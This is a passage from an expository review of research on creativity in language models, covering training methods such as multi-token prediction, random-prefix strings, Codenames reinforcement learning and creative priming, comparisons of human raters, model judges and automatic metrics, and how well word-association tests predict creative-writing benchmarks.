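They tested the explanation by putting the parent first in every example. Next-word training then worked better, as predicted, because choosing children for a parent that is already on the page needs no planning. But it still scored far below a method that predicts several items at once, even when that method used the harder order. So the need to plan for a parent that comes last explains only part of the gap.

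### Learning several words at once

In the alternative method, the model predicts both children and the parent without seeing any of them. This removes the shortcut, because the model can't infer the parent from the children. Nagarajan and colleagues combined this method with ordinary next-word training in Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters (adjustable connections). The combination raised the score nearly fivefold on sibling discovery and on a harder task, triangle discovery.

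In triangle discovery, the model has to name three points in a network that all link to each other. The researchers compare this to Benjamin Franklin's "Your argument is sound, nothing but sound", where "sound" means both "valid" and "noise". Both meanings have to suit an argument and share a word. None of the three points is a natural place to start, so reordering the training examples wouldn't help.

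They also tried diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-word model of similar size. Predicting several items at once helped models this small much less, and sometimes not at all.

The next-word models lost most of their points by copying training examples. The researchers chose Gemma's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to suit next-word training, so the comparison wasn't biased against these models. But a score "five times as high" can still be low, and the researchers say that every method produced far too little variety on some of these simple tasks.

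### Random letters before the answer

Language models usually get their variety from the random choice of each next word. Nagarajan and colleagues instead added a meaningless string of ten random capital letters before each training example. To get a new answer, they gave the trained model a new string.

Normally, a model that always chooses the most probable next word gives the same answer every time. With the random letters, it gave many different answers, and a good share of them were correct and new. Adding the letters worked at least as well as picking words at random. Without them, Gemma scored almost nothing even when it picked words at random, because it kept producing the same few outputs.

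Nobody knows exactly why the random letters help, since they had no connection to the examples they came with. One suggestion is that a random string fixes a single idea before the model starts writing, so that it doesn't have to track many partial ideas while choosing each word. For the smaller next-word models, there is a simpler explanation on the sibling and triangle tasks. These models could choose only from the 50 most probable items at each step, although the sibling task had 2,500 children, and a different string could make a different 50 available. This can't explain Gemma's results, because the researchers didn't set such a limit for it. The letters didn't help diffusion models.

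### How far the toy results reach

The researchers also tested the effect of predicting several words at once on news summaries. On one dataset, larger models wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality. The gain did not always appear on a second dataset, and smaller models didn't show it. Summaries leave little room for invention, so this is a weak test of creativity, but it is the study's only test on ordinary text.

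Nagarajan and colleagues argue that failing a simple task guarantees failure on harder ones. That would hold for the same model trained in the same way, but leading models are far larger and go through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They can also reason in writing before they answer. A reasoning model could write down "sneakers", list things that go with it, and only then write the joke. Working in this order would turn the task into its easier, parent-first version.

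The study tested neither reinforcement learning nor written reasoning. Its authors doubt that written reasoning is an efficient way to find varied ideas, since a model might have to write out a huge number of candidates. That worry is reasonable if the model has to search through all possible jokes, but a model that can already think of a few good punchlines doesn't need to.

### Measuring how far a leap goes

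In sibling discovery, every new and correct answer counts as equally creative. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) wanted a graded score. Their artificial world is a network with labeled links. The model gets a starting point, an end point, and lists of labels that its route must include or avoid, and it has to find the route from memory.

The score multiplies novelty by utility, as Simonton's formula does:

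novelty = *a* × number of links + *b* × average surprise of the labels

utility = (1 + *c* × number of required labels) × (1 + *d* × number of forbidden labels)

Rare labels are more surprising. The researchers choose the weights *a* to *d*. For example, suppose *a* and *b* are 1, and *c* and *d* are 0.5. A route with three links and an average surprise of 2 has a novelty of 5. If the rules require one label and forbid another, and the route follows both, its utility is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so it scores 5 × 2.25 = 11.25. A route that breaks any rule has zero utility, so it scores zero.

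This formula rates longer routes as more novel. "Sneakers" joins shoes and spies in two steps, and a connection through six other ideas would score higher but usually make a worse joke. As defined, a route could even gain novelty by going back and forth along the same link. The formula also doesn't check whether the route appeared in training, and that check was the main strength of sibling discovery.

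Schapiro and colleagues trained next-word models with about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters and varied their shape. Bigger models scored higher. At 100 million parameters, models with about eight layers (successive stages of processing) did best, and those with two to four or more than twelve did clearly worse. The smaller models mostly failed by inventing links or points that didn't exist. The largest models made far fewer of these mistakes, and routes that were invalid in other ways were almost as common as the invented links and points.

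At every size, routes became less novel as the number of rules increased. The researchers conclude that this trade-off casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form, which goes well beyond the evidence. Their largest model has a twentieth of Gemma 2B's parameters, and they didn't compare its routes with the most novel routes that the rules allowed. They also cite a mathematical result by one of them, Lav Varshney, that limits how novel and useful the products of any combinational creativity can be at once. If that limit explains the trade-off, people should face it too. The study doesn't test whether training on these networks helps with anything else.

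### Learning to play Codenames

Codenames is a board game about finding links between real words. One player knows which words on the table are the targets and gives a one-word clue to lead a teammate to as many of them as possible, but not to any other words. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". Giving a good clue resembles solving a Remote Associates item, but the link also mustn't fit the wrong words.

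Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a simplified version. The models practised both giving clues and guessing. When a model gave a clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed the words, and the reward was:

share of targets found − share of other words chosen − share of guesses not on the board

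Suppose there are four targets and three other words. If Gemini picks three targets and one wrong word in response to a clue, the reward is 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42. No one has to judge whether the clue is creative, and a strange clue is rewarded only if it helps Gemini find the targets.

But much of the training didn't require remote associations. Each board combined words from two topics, which Claude Opus had helped to list. The words for "ocean" included "tide", "wave" and "salt", and rarer words such as "pelagic" and "halocline". In most of the examples, all the targets came from a single topic. Connecting "tide" and "wave" to the ocean takes little more than vocabulary, whereas the clue "platform" for "chair" and "altar" is much closer to a leap.

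After training on 3,680 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures from ten creativity tests. Most of the gains were small:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 1.7B before | 1.7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Associates Test | 34.3% | 35.1% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Different words across 100 lists of ten unrelated words | 25.9% | 28.3% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| Matching captions to New Yorker cartoons | 57.1% | 59.6% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
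| Connections, whole puzzles | 50.8% | 47.2% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 80.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 56.7% |

The improvement on cartoon captions is the best sign of transfer in the table, since all three models improved and the task looks nothing like Codenames. The largest model gained less than one percentage point on the Remote Associates Test, which is much closer to the game. Deshpande and colleagues give no error ranges, so some of these differences may be chance.

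Connections also resembles Codenames, but the largest model got worse at it after training. It reasoned for longer and put the same word in two groups 17 times, up from 7. With reasoning switched off, it solved 27.3% of the puzzles both before and after training. The training evidently hadn't damaged the model's knowledge of word links, but it hadn't improved its immediate answers much either.

The smallest model gained more in maths than in creativity, and the variety of its word lists fell by half. Deshpande and colleagues see a pattern in which small models become more precise and larger ones more varied, but three models are weak evidence for that. The maths results are especially uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the largest model's drop amounts to four of them.

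The study also lacks a comparison that would show whether the word associations mattered. All three models wrote longer answers after training, and the smallest wrote about two and a half times as much. Reinforcement learning on some other game might have had the same effect. The researchers acknowledge this and say they didn't run the comparison mainly because of cost.

### A second model that suggests where to start

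In Codenames training, a clue that earns a high reward becomes more likely. Albalak and colleagues call this kind of training a creative paradox, because the more often a model repeats its past successes, the less original they become. Their method, creative priming, trains only a second model, which writes a short piece of advice (a primer) for each prompt. That model earns a reward when its primers lead to good answers that differ from the answering model's usual ones and from each other.

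Like the random letters, primers vary what the model reads before it starts, so that each answer has a different starting point. Primers also give the model useful information about the task.

The amount of training on past successes seemed to matter. Albalak and colleagues trained an answering model directly and increased the number of answers it tried per prompt from 8 to 64. As the number rose, the model's answers moved further from the original model's, but both their quality and the number of distinct ideas were lowest at 64. The best version, which tried 32, still scored below creative priming on every combined measure of creativity. This supports the idea of a paradox, though it shows the problem for only one reward formula.

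Asking an untrained model for advice helped much less. It led to an average of 4.5 novel, good and distinct answers out of 64 per prompt, compared with 22.8 for the trained primer model. So most of the gain came from training, not just from giving the answering model 64 different prompts.

One published example makes it less clear what the primer model had learned. The task is to describe the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. The primer suggests an object that shouldn't exist in that era, such as a hand-carved wooden tablet that glows blue. The answering model then describes a hand-carved obsidian tablet with faintly pulsing strands of metal. Albalak and colleagues say their method teaches a creative process without reinforcing particular answers, but here the primer supplied most of the idea, including anything that might count as a leap.

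The method transfers to other models. The researchers trained the primer model with Qwen3-8B as the answering model, then paired it with two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-nano). The number of distinct answers rose by a factor of 4.5 to 10, with no loss of quality. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number rose from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64. This suggests that the model could produce many more ideas than it did when it got the same prompt 64 times.

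All these results come from the same 100 open-ended prompts, so they show transfer between models but not between tasks. A primer can give the answering model new knowledge or skills only if the primer itself contains them. A better test would use prompts that need a specific hidden link, such as a request for new jokes like the one about sneakers, and count how many punchlines connect both halves of the joke.

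## Who decides what is creative: human raters, model judges and automatic metrics

CREATE can check whether each relation in a chain is true. Researchers can't check a short story that way, so they ask people or language models to judge it, or use a program to compute a score from its words.

### Asking experts without giving them a definition

The Consensual Assessment Technique, which Amabile introduced in 1982, avoids arguments over the definition of creativity by leaving it to the judges. According to Amabile and Pillemer's *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (2012), a product is creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is.

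The researcher gives many people the same open task, such as making a collage. Experts in the field then rate each result against the others, not against the field's masterpieces. The experts work alone, see the results in different random orders, and get no training. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, add that experts judging a new task should also rate qualities such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they are simply calling well-made work creative. If the experts' agreement reaches 0.70, where 1 is perfect, the researcher can average their ratings.

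Agreement counts as evidence because the judges rate independently and nobody has told them what to look for. If each followed a private taste, their ratings would have little in common. But Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, warn that agreement alone isn't enough, since non-experts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium. They trust experts because a field's experts define what counts as creative in it at a given time. That makes expert judgement valid almost by definition, but they concede that a field may need a new generation to recognise its greatest advances.

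Creativity ratings depend heavily on who the judges are. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues had ten experts and 106 students rate more than 200 poems. The experts' agreement was 0.83, while groups of ten students averaged 0.58 and all 106 students together reached 0.94. These figures rise with the number of raters, and they imply an average correlation of only about 0.13 between two students and 0.33 between two experts. The students' combined ratings correlated at only 0.22 with the experts', so a large group can produce very stable ratings of something other than what experts mean by creativity. For short stories, the correlation between students and experts was much higher, at 0.71.

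### Two hundred stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human readers, a model judge and seven automatic metrics on the same 200 short stories. Half came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from each other's prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the other half, 20 stories each, from different prompts on the forum. Neither the readers nor the model judge was told who had written each story.

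The 115 readers ranged from professors to people outside universities, so they were not an expert panel. They gave 441 sets of ratings, just over two per story, scoring each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions: authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, used the same definitions and had written none of the stories.

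| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity (a personal voice) | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers saw little difference between the two sets of stories. They rated the AI stories higher on elaboration and authenticity, but chance could easily explain the differences on the other dimensions. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all eleven dimensions and gave every AI story full marks on six of them.

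Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias. The claim is convincing for novelty, where Llama's gap was 0.70 points and the readers' was 0.15. But on overall creativity the gaps were almost the same (0.10 and 0.11), partly because Llama had already given the human stories 4.90, which left no room for a larger gap. A judge may also prefer a text because it is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes about models that judge their own text. The readers also leaned towards the AI stories on ten of the eleven dimensions.

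The human stories may also have lost some quality in translation. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and those who chose to read in Italian saw the human stories as translated by Gemini 3 Pro.

### How well the scores agreed

For the human-written stories, Llama's ratings matched readers' ratings most closely on elaboration, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

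The automatic metrics did worse. One of them, perplexity, measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words at each step would have the same perplexity.

Another metric, the Creativity Index, checks a text for wording that already exists on the web. For a given length *L*, it is the share of words that fall outside any matching run of *L* or more words. Suppose a 20-word sentence shares one six-word run with the web and nothing longer. If *L* is 5 or 6, the other 14 words count as unique, which gives a score of 0.70. If *L* is 7, all 20 words count as unique, which gives 1.00. Tutone and colleagues added up the scores for every length from 5 to 12. Their other metrics measure variety in words, meaning or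 grammatical patterns.

The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with the readers' ratings of overall creativity. The highest correlation for any metric was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and elaboration. Stories with higher perplexity got slightly lower ratings for effectiveness (−0.23), perhaps because unpredictable prose is harder to follow.

Some of this disagreement must come from the readers themselves. If they agreed no better than Kaufman and Baer's students did on short stories, even a perfect measure of general opinion would correlate at only about 0.45 with an average of two ratings. The Creativity Index still looks useless by that standard, but Llama's correlation of 0.23 looks less bad.

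The readers' ratings of overall creativity rose with their ratings on all ten other dimensions, most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. This fits the standard definition of creativity, with Boden's criterion of surprise added. Llama's overall score was most closely related to elaboration and had no relation to surprise or usefulness. Tutone and colleagues conclude that Llama relied on surface features.

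The evidence for that is weaker than it appears, because Llama's creativity scores barely varied. Llama deducted about 10 points out of a possible 500 from the human stories and none from the AI stories. The readers also rated all eleven dimensions together, so liking a story overall could raise every score. Llama scored each dimension in a separate conversation, because early tests in which it scored them all at once had the same problem.

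### Other model judges

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three trained raters and got better agreement. The raters and six small or older models judged 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the raters', close to the correlation between CREATE's score and its raters' judgments. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini.

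Lyu and colleagues also had the models rate how much each of 26 standards mattered in judging creativity. Earlier research had found that people use all 26, but on average the models rated only 17 as important. They rated novelty highest and mostly rated a product's brand, fashionability and mass-market appeal as unimportant. In a further experiment with Kickstarter products, adding this kind of information changed people's creativity ratings but hardly affected the models'. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether factors such as a famous brand should count towards a product's creativity.

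Model judges also disagree with each other. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), the average of three model judges had a reliability between 0.48 and 0.67, depending on which quality they were rating, which is below the 0.70 that Amabile asks of human judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* lists studies in which model judges favoured longer answers or changed their choice when the answers appeared in a different order.

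### Where the measures contradict one another

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested four measures on three tasks. For each task, they collected texts labelled creative and uncreative, then checked whether the measures could tell them apart. A creative text should have a higher Creativity Index, perplexity and judge's score, and should use fewer common grammatical patterns. Each cell gives the creative set first:

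| Task | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common pattern | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots: human / AI | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 77.3% / 96.7% | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Solutions: unconventional / conventional | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 38.7% / 31.9% | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Research papers: accepted / rejected | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 54.6% / 63.2% | 2.84 / 2.85 |

On plots, the Creativity Index clearly favours the human set, while perplexity slightly favours the AI set. The grammatical measure ranks the two sets correctly for plots and papers but incorrectly for solutions. Measures of wording may miss an unusual use for a hairdryer if it is described in an ordinary sentence. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tells the two sets apart for plots and solutions but not for papers.

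The labels also have problems. Lu and colleagues labelled every human plot creative and every AI plot uncreative, so a measure could do well by detecting machine writing. Conference reviewers accept papers for many reasons besides creativity, although the researchers matched the papers on soundness and presentation. When annotators saw one text from each set, they picked the one labelled creative 73% of the time.

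Still, Claude preferred the human plots, whereas Llama preferred the AI stories. So not all model judges favour AI writing, or at least not strongly enough for the bias to show up everywhere.

Lu and colleagues found that the judge was inconsistent in two ways that don't depend on how creativity is defined. When they changed "is the solution conventional?" to "unconventional?", about 20% of its verdicts contradicted its earlier ones. When they repeated the same evaluation three times, the results were consistent only 40% of the time. The Creativity Index is also sensitive to its settings. With one reference collection, the gap between human and AI plots was 0.18 when *L* was 5, but 0.05 when the index averaged lengths from 5 to 11. The gap shrinks because few texts share long runs of words with the web, so nearly all of them score close to 1 at longer lengths.

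### One phrase and three possible rankings

For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely and mark phrases that were novel, made sense and suited their context. One phrase that qualified was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", from a human story. Writers marked GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" and Claude 4.1's "tape suspended between her fingers like a frozen gesture" as unsuited to their context.

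The rarity metric, a form of perplexity based on word sequences in a huge collection of text, ranks the whisper first, the tape second and the heart last. A model judge that rewards detail, as Llama seemed to, might rank the tape first and the heart second. That ranking is hypothetical, but the other two rankings come from the study. The writer who chose the heart praised its physical image and its foreshadowing of emotion, a quality that depends on the surrounding story.

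Rarity is a weak signal of creativity. In a set of 8,618 judgments, about 9% of those on the rarest quarter of phrases were that the phrase was creative, while writers marked 7% of all phrases as novel. Relying on rarity would also miss many good phrases, since a quarter of the creative ones were less rare than average.

On another set of passages, GPT-5's count of novel phrases predicted expert writers' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did. But model judges were poor at finding phrases that didn't suit their context, and suiting the context is the effectiveness part of the standard definition of creativity.

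These writers also disagreed with Tutone and colleagues' readers about AI writing. Their odds of calling a phrase creative were about half as high when GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 wrote it as when a human did, though each model wrote only five passages. The judges here were tougher, and the models were compared with stronger human fiction, from the *New Yorker* rather than a Reddit forum.

### Do the same models lead in every domain?

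If creativity were a single ability, a model that led in one domain should lead in others. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, tested 17 models on eight tasks in creative writing, divergent thinking and logical reasoning, which here means finding unusual solutions to maths and coding problems. They report that success in one domain rarely carries over to another. Their scores, which run from 0 to 1, give a more mixed picture:

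| Model | Creative writing | Divergent thinking | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.571 | 0.768 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.518 | 0.722 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.385 | 0.736 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.424 | 0.672 | 0.278 |

DeepSeek-V3 came first in all three domains. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between writing and logical reasoning is 0.67, mostly because of the gap between the seven leading models and the ten smaller open ones. Among those ten, the correlation is about −0.37. General ability seems to raise every score, and once models are closer in ability, a model that does well at writing may do poorly at logical reasoning. Ten models are too few to establish a negative relationship, though.

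Hou and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from individual measures of quality, novelty and diversity, which they score separately. The measures of novelty are often only weakly related. For example, surprise in short stories and originality in code correlate at −0.25. They argue that this is because novelty always depends on a comparison. A story can be new compared with the web and a program can be new compared with known solutions, so a model may achieve one without the other.

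### Bad instruments or several qualities?

A judge that contradicts itself when a question changes slightly is unreliable, however creativity is defined. Other disagreements make sense if creativity has several parts. For example, the Creativity Index detects new wording, so it can miss a new idea in a plain sentence. Some disagreement also reflects taste, and *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) warns that a majority vote can erase meaningful differences between raters.

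One reply is to stop looking for a single score. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measure the breadth of a model's ideas separately from how well its answer does the job. For breadth, the model suggests ten possible next steps, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If *p* is the probability of a group, then:

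semantic entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over all groups)

Suppose a model must retrieve a key from behind a radiator. If hooks get 60% of the probability, magnets 30% and sticky tape 10%, the entropy is about 0.90. If every suggestion is a hook, the entropy is 0, even if the wording varies.

To validate semantic entropy, three people compared the breadth of three models' ideas on 50 practical problems. Its chance-corrected agreement with their majority view was 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a measure based on embeddings and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on wording. A group of GPT-4o agents judged whether the answers worked. They matched the majority human verdict 84.7% of the time on these problems and 83.0% on stories, about as often as individual annotators did. Agents using the smaller GPT-4o mini matched it 55.3% of the time on the practical problems. The researchers did not have people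 check the research ideas, which require specialists to judge.

The scores for breadth and for how well the answers worked were nearly unrelated, which supports keeping them separate. Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, tied for the highest breadth on the practical problems (2.19) but scored only 0.22 for how well its answers worked. GPT-4o scored 2.08 and 0.63, respectively. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models don't explore more widely, but the breadth scores may have had little room to differ. With natural logarithms, ten completely different and equally likely ideas score 2.30, and all 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19.

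The breadth score also doesn't measure novelty. A model would score very well with ten different but obvious ideas, and would score 0 if it suggested the same original idea every time. The judges may also reject an unusual solution as unworkable because they have never seen it work.

Separate scores keep variety from masking a model's poor quality, but anyone who wants to rank models must still combine them. Hou and colleagues average their three scores, which puts Mistral-7B (0.423) ahead of Qwen2.5-7B (0.406). Multiplying the scores, as Simonton does with his, would narrowly reverse that order because Mistral's quality score is much lower.

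*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports the objection that a scoring guide fixes its dimensions in advance, while creative work may be good in a way the guide's designers never anticipated. Experts using Amabile's method can reward such work because they aren't given a list of qualities to score, but their ratings alone won't explain what they saw in it.

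## Do creativity test scores predict creative work?

Psychologists check a creativity test by comparing its scores with something outside the test, such as how much creative work people have done. For the Divergent Association Task, which asks people to name unrelated words, part of this evidence is indirect and relies on a second test. Schapiro and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on the task correlated at about 0.32 to 0.51 with their scores on the Alternative Uses Task. Scores on that second test correlated at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with people's own reports of their creative achievements. If the Divergent Association Task were related to achievement only through what it shares with the Alternative Uses Task, its correlation with achievement would be the product of these two correlations, between 0.05 and 0.11, and would account for at most about 1% of the differences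 in achievement.

The real figure may be higher, because two correlations don't determine a third. Nakajima and colleagues mention studies that link semantic distance more directly to people's real-world creative behaviour. The figure for people need not hold for language models, though, because they may reach the same score in a different way.

Schapiro and colleagues therefore compared 55 models' scores on four word tests with seven existing benchmarks of more open-ended work. The tests were the Remote Associates Test, the Divergent Association Task, its conditional version with a cue word, and the association chains of PACE. Six of the benchmarks depend on general ability to very different degrees, if a model's overall rating on Chatbot Arena stands for general ability:

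| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, creative writing | People's votes between two models' texts | 0.98 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Quality of creative writing | 0.83 |
| Mazur's story benchmark | Quality of short stories, from 0 to 10 | 0.79 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas based on a single keyword | 0.24 |
| NoveltyBench | Useful and different answers to the same request | −0.27 |
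| Hivemind | Variety in answers to the same open question | −0.67 |

Voters on Chatbot Arena rank models for creative writing in almost the same order as they rank them overall, but more capable models tend to give less varied answers. The seventh benchmark, Kombine, covers combinational creativity. Its scores also seem to rise with general ability, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest, at 52.1, and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scores lowest, at 18.5.

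### Taking out general ability

Schapiro and colleagues evaluate each test on validity and specificity. Validity is the correlation between the test and a benchmark. Specificity is the correlation that remains after they remove general ability from the benchmark.

To calculate specificity, they predict each model's benchmark score from its overall Chatbot Arena rating and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They subtract this prediction from the actual score, then correlate the differences with scores on the creativity test. Suppose two models both have a predicted writing rating of 1,400, but one gets 1,450 and the other 1,350. The differences are +50 and −50, and the first model would usually score higher on a test with high specificity.

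Models with similar knowledge can differ a lot in how well they write. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored 87% and 88% on MMLU-Pro, but their EQ-Bench writing ratings were 1,301 and 2,019. A useful creativity test should help predict differences like this.

Schapiro and colleagues also proved a limit on specificity. If *v* is a test's validity and *R* is the size of the correlation between the benchmark and the scores that general ability predicts for it, then:

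specificity ≤ *v* × √(1 − *R*²) + *R* × √(1 − *v*²)

If *R* is 0.87, even a perfectly valid test (*v* = 1) can have a specificity of at most √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49. For creative writing on Chatbot Arena, where *R* is 0.98, the limit is 0.20.

Geometry helps explain why. After subtracting the average from a list of scores, we can treat the list as an arrow, like an embedding. The correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. When *R* is 0.87, the benchmark's arrow is about 60 degrees from the arrow for the leftovers. A perfectly valid test's arrow points in the same direction as the benchmark's, so its correlation with the leftovers is the cosine of that same angle, about 0.49.

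A less valid test can correlate more strongly with the part of creative performance that general ability doesn't explain. With the same benchmark and a validity of 0.7, the limit on that correlation rises to 0.97. The theorem therefore doesn't justify low specificity in a test with only moderate validity. But low specificity isn't always a fault, because if good writing depends mostly on general ability, an excellent test of writing will mostly measure general ability too.

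### Which tests predict writing?

These are the writing results from the first version of the paper, which Schapiro and colleagues submitted in May 2026. Each cell gives validity first, then specificity, using scores averaged over three sets of embeddings where the test needs them:

| Test | Chatbot Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.51 / 0.05 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.49 |
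| Conditional version | −0.04 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.43 |
| PACE | 0.79 / 0.11 | 0.73 / 0.21 | 0.75 / 0.14 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.76 / −0.02 | 0.57 / −0.04 | 0.50 / 0.07 |

PACE has the highest validity on all three benchmarks, but most of that validity disappears after controlling for general ability. The same happens to the Remote Associates Test, which Schapiro and colleagues describe as effectively a proxy for general ability. Someone who already knows a model's overall ranking would learn almost nothing more about its writing from either test.

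The Divergent Association Task is the only test with statistically significant specificity, which it shows on both EQ-Bench and Mazur's stories. Schapiro and colleagues call it the best predictor of creative writing in both versions of the paper. This is surprising because random nouns score so well on it. A large vocabulary and a habit of avoiding the obvious next word might help with both the test and creative writing, but the study doesn't test this.

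The evidence is also weaker than the word "best" suggests. The May version reports 36 specificities based on the averaged scores, counting the conditional version's novelty and appropriateness separately. Only these two are significant, and about two would be significant by chance even if no test had any specificity. Both results concern writing, which counts in the task's favour, but the writing benchmarks overlap, so one chance result could easily appear twice.

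The results also depend on the choice of embeddings. With the usual GloVe embeddings, the three specificities in the May version were −0.01, 0.28 and 0.39, and none was significant. In the November version, one of the three was significant.

The comparison with Mazur's stories used only about 20 models and an old set of grades. Mazur has since changed the judges and replaced the grades with a ranking based on pairwise comparisons. Schapiro and colleagues kept the old grades because later versions covered at most ten of their models.

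### A test for scientific ideas that later disappeared

None of the four tests significantly predicted scores on LiveIdeaBench, where a panel of model judges rates short research ideas for qualities such as originality, feasibility and clarity. In the May version, Schapiro and colleagues proposed the Divergent Remote Association Test to fill this gap. It requires ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but could each apply metaphorically to all four given words.

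The scoring program keeps a noun only if its embedding is closer to at least one of the four given words than 90% of random nouns are. The score is the average distance between the remaining nouns, or zero if fewer than three remain. In the paper's example, the four given words are "heartbeat", "oscillator", "pipeline" and "topology". An answer with "river", "symphony" and "skeleton" scores 82.0. An answer with "rhythm", "pulse" and "flow" scores 71.3 because its words are more alike. An answer with "sunrise", "meteor" and "quasar" scores zero because none of its words is close enough to any of the four given words.

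This combination sounds much closer to an associative leap than a list of unrelated words does, although the program requires a noun to be close to only one of the four words. On 21 models, the new test had a validity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.52. Schapiro and colleagues also found that the Remote Associates Test and the Divergent Association Task together explained only 1% of the variation in the idea scores, and that adding the new test raised this to 29%.

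The November version no longer includes the test, and there were good reasons to be cautious about its results. With 21 models, a measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2 to 0.8. Schapiro and colleagues had also tried several designs and compared them using the same benchmark. The correlation was 0.18 with two given words, 0.41 with three and 0.57 with four. It fell to 0.24 when they replaced the four scientific terms with words from a general database. Choosing the best of several designs tends to exaggerate how well it works, so a fair check would need models that weren't used to make the choice. The large effect of scientific terms also suggests that the test may partly measure knowledge of scientific vocabulary.

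### A program that beats every model

The Divergent Association Task may help rank models as writers, but a program that can't write outscores all of them. The program starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun that is least similar, on average, to those already chosen until its answer is complete. Programmers call this method greedy because it takes the best option at each step without planning ahead.

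Over 120 runs, the greedy program averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the 55 models and 78.4 for people. The human average uses only GloVe, while the other two combine three sets of embeddings, so the gap between models and people is uncertain. This difference in scoring doesn't affect the program's 13-point lead over the models.

If the correlation with writing is real, it must come from abilities that high-scoring models usually have and the program lacks. Training a model to score higher on the task could break that correlation, because the model might learn to imitate the program instead of becoming a better writer.

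### The same list forty times

In November, Schapiro and colleagues added an analysis of the words that models actually wrote. They asked each model for 40 lists of ten words, or 400 words in total, at each of three temperatures. These are the results for three models at the lowest temperature:

| Model | Rank on the task | Most repeated word | Different words out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1st | "quasar", in 39 of 40 lists | 98 |
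| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5th | "justice", in all 40 lists | 131 |
| Command R+ | 14th | "galaxy", in 7 of 40 lists | 351 |

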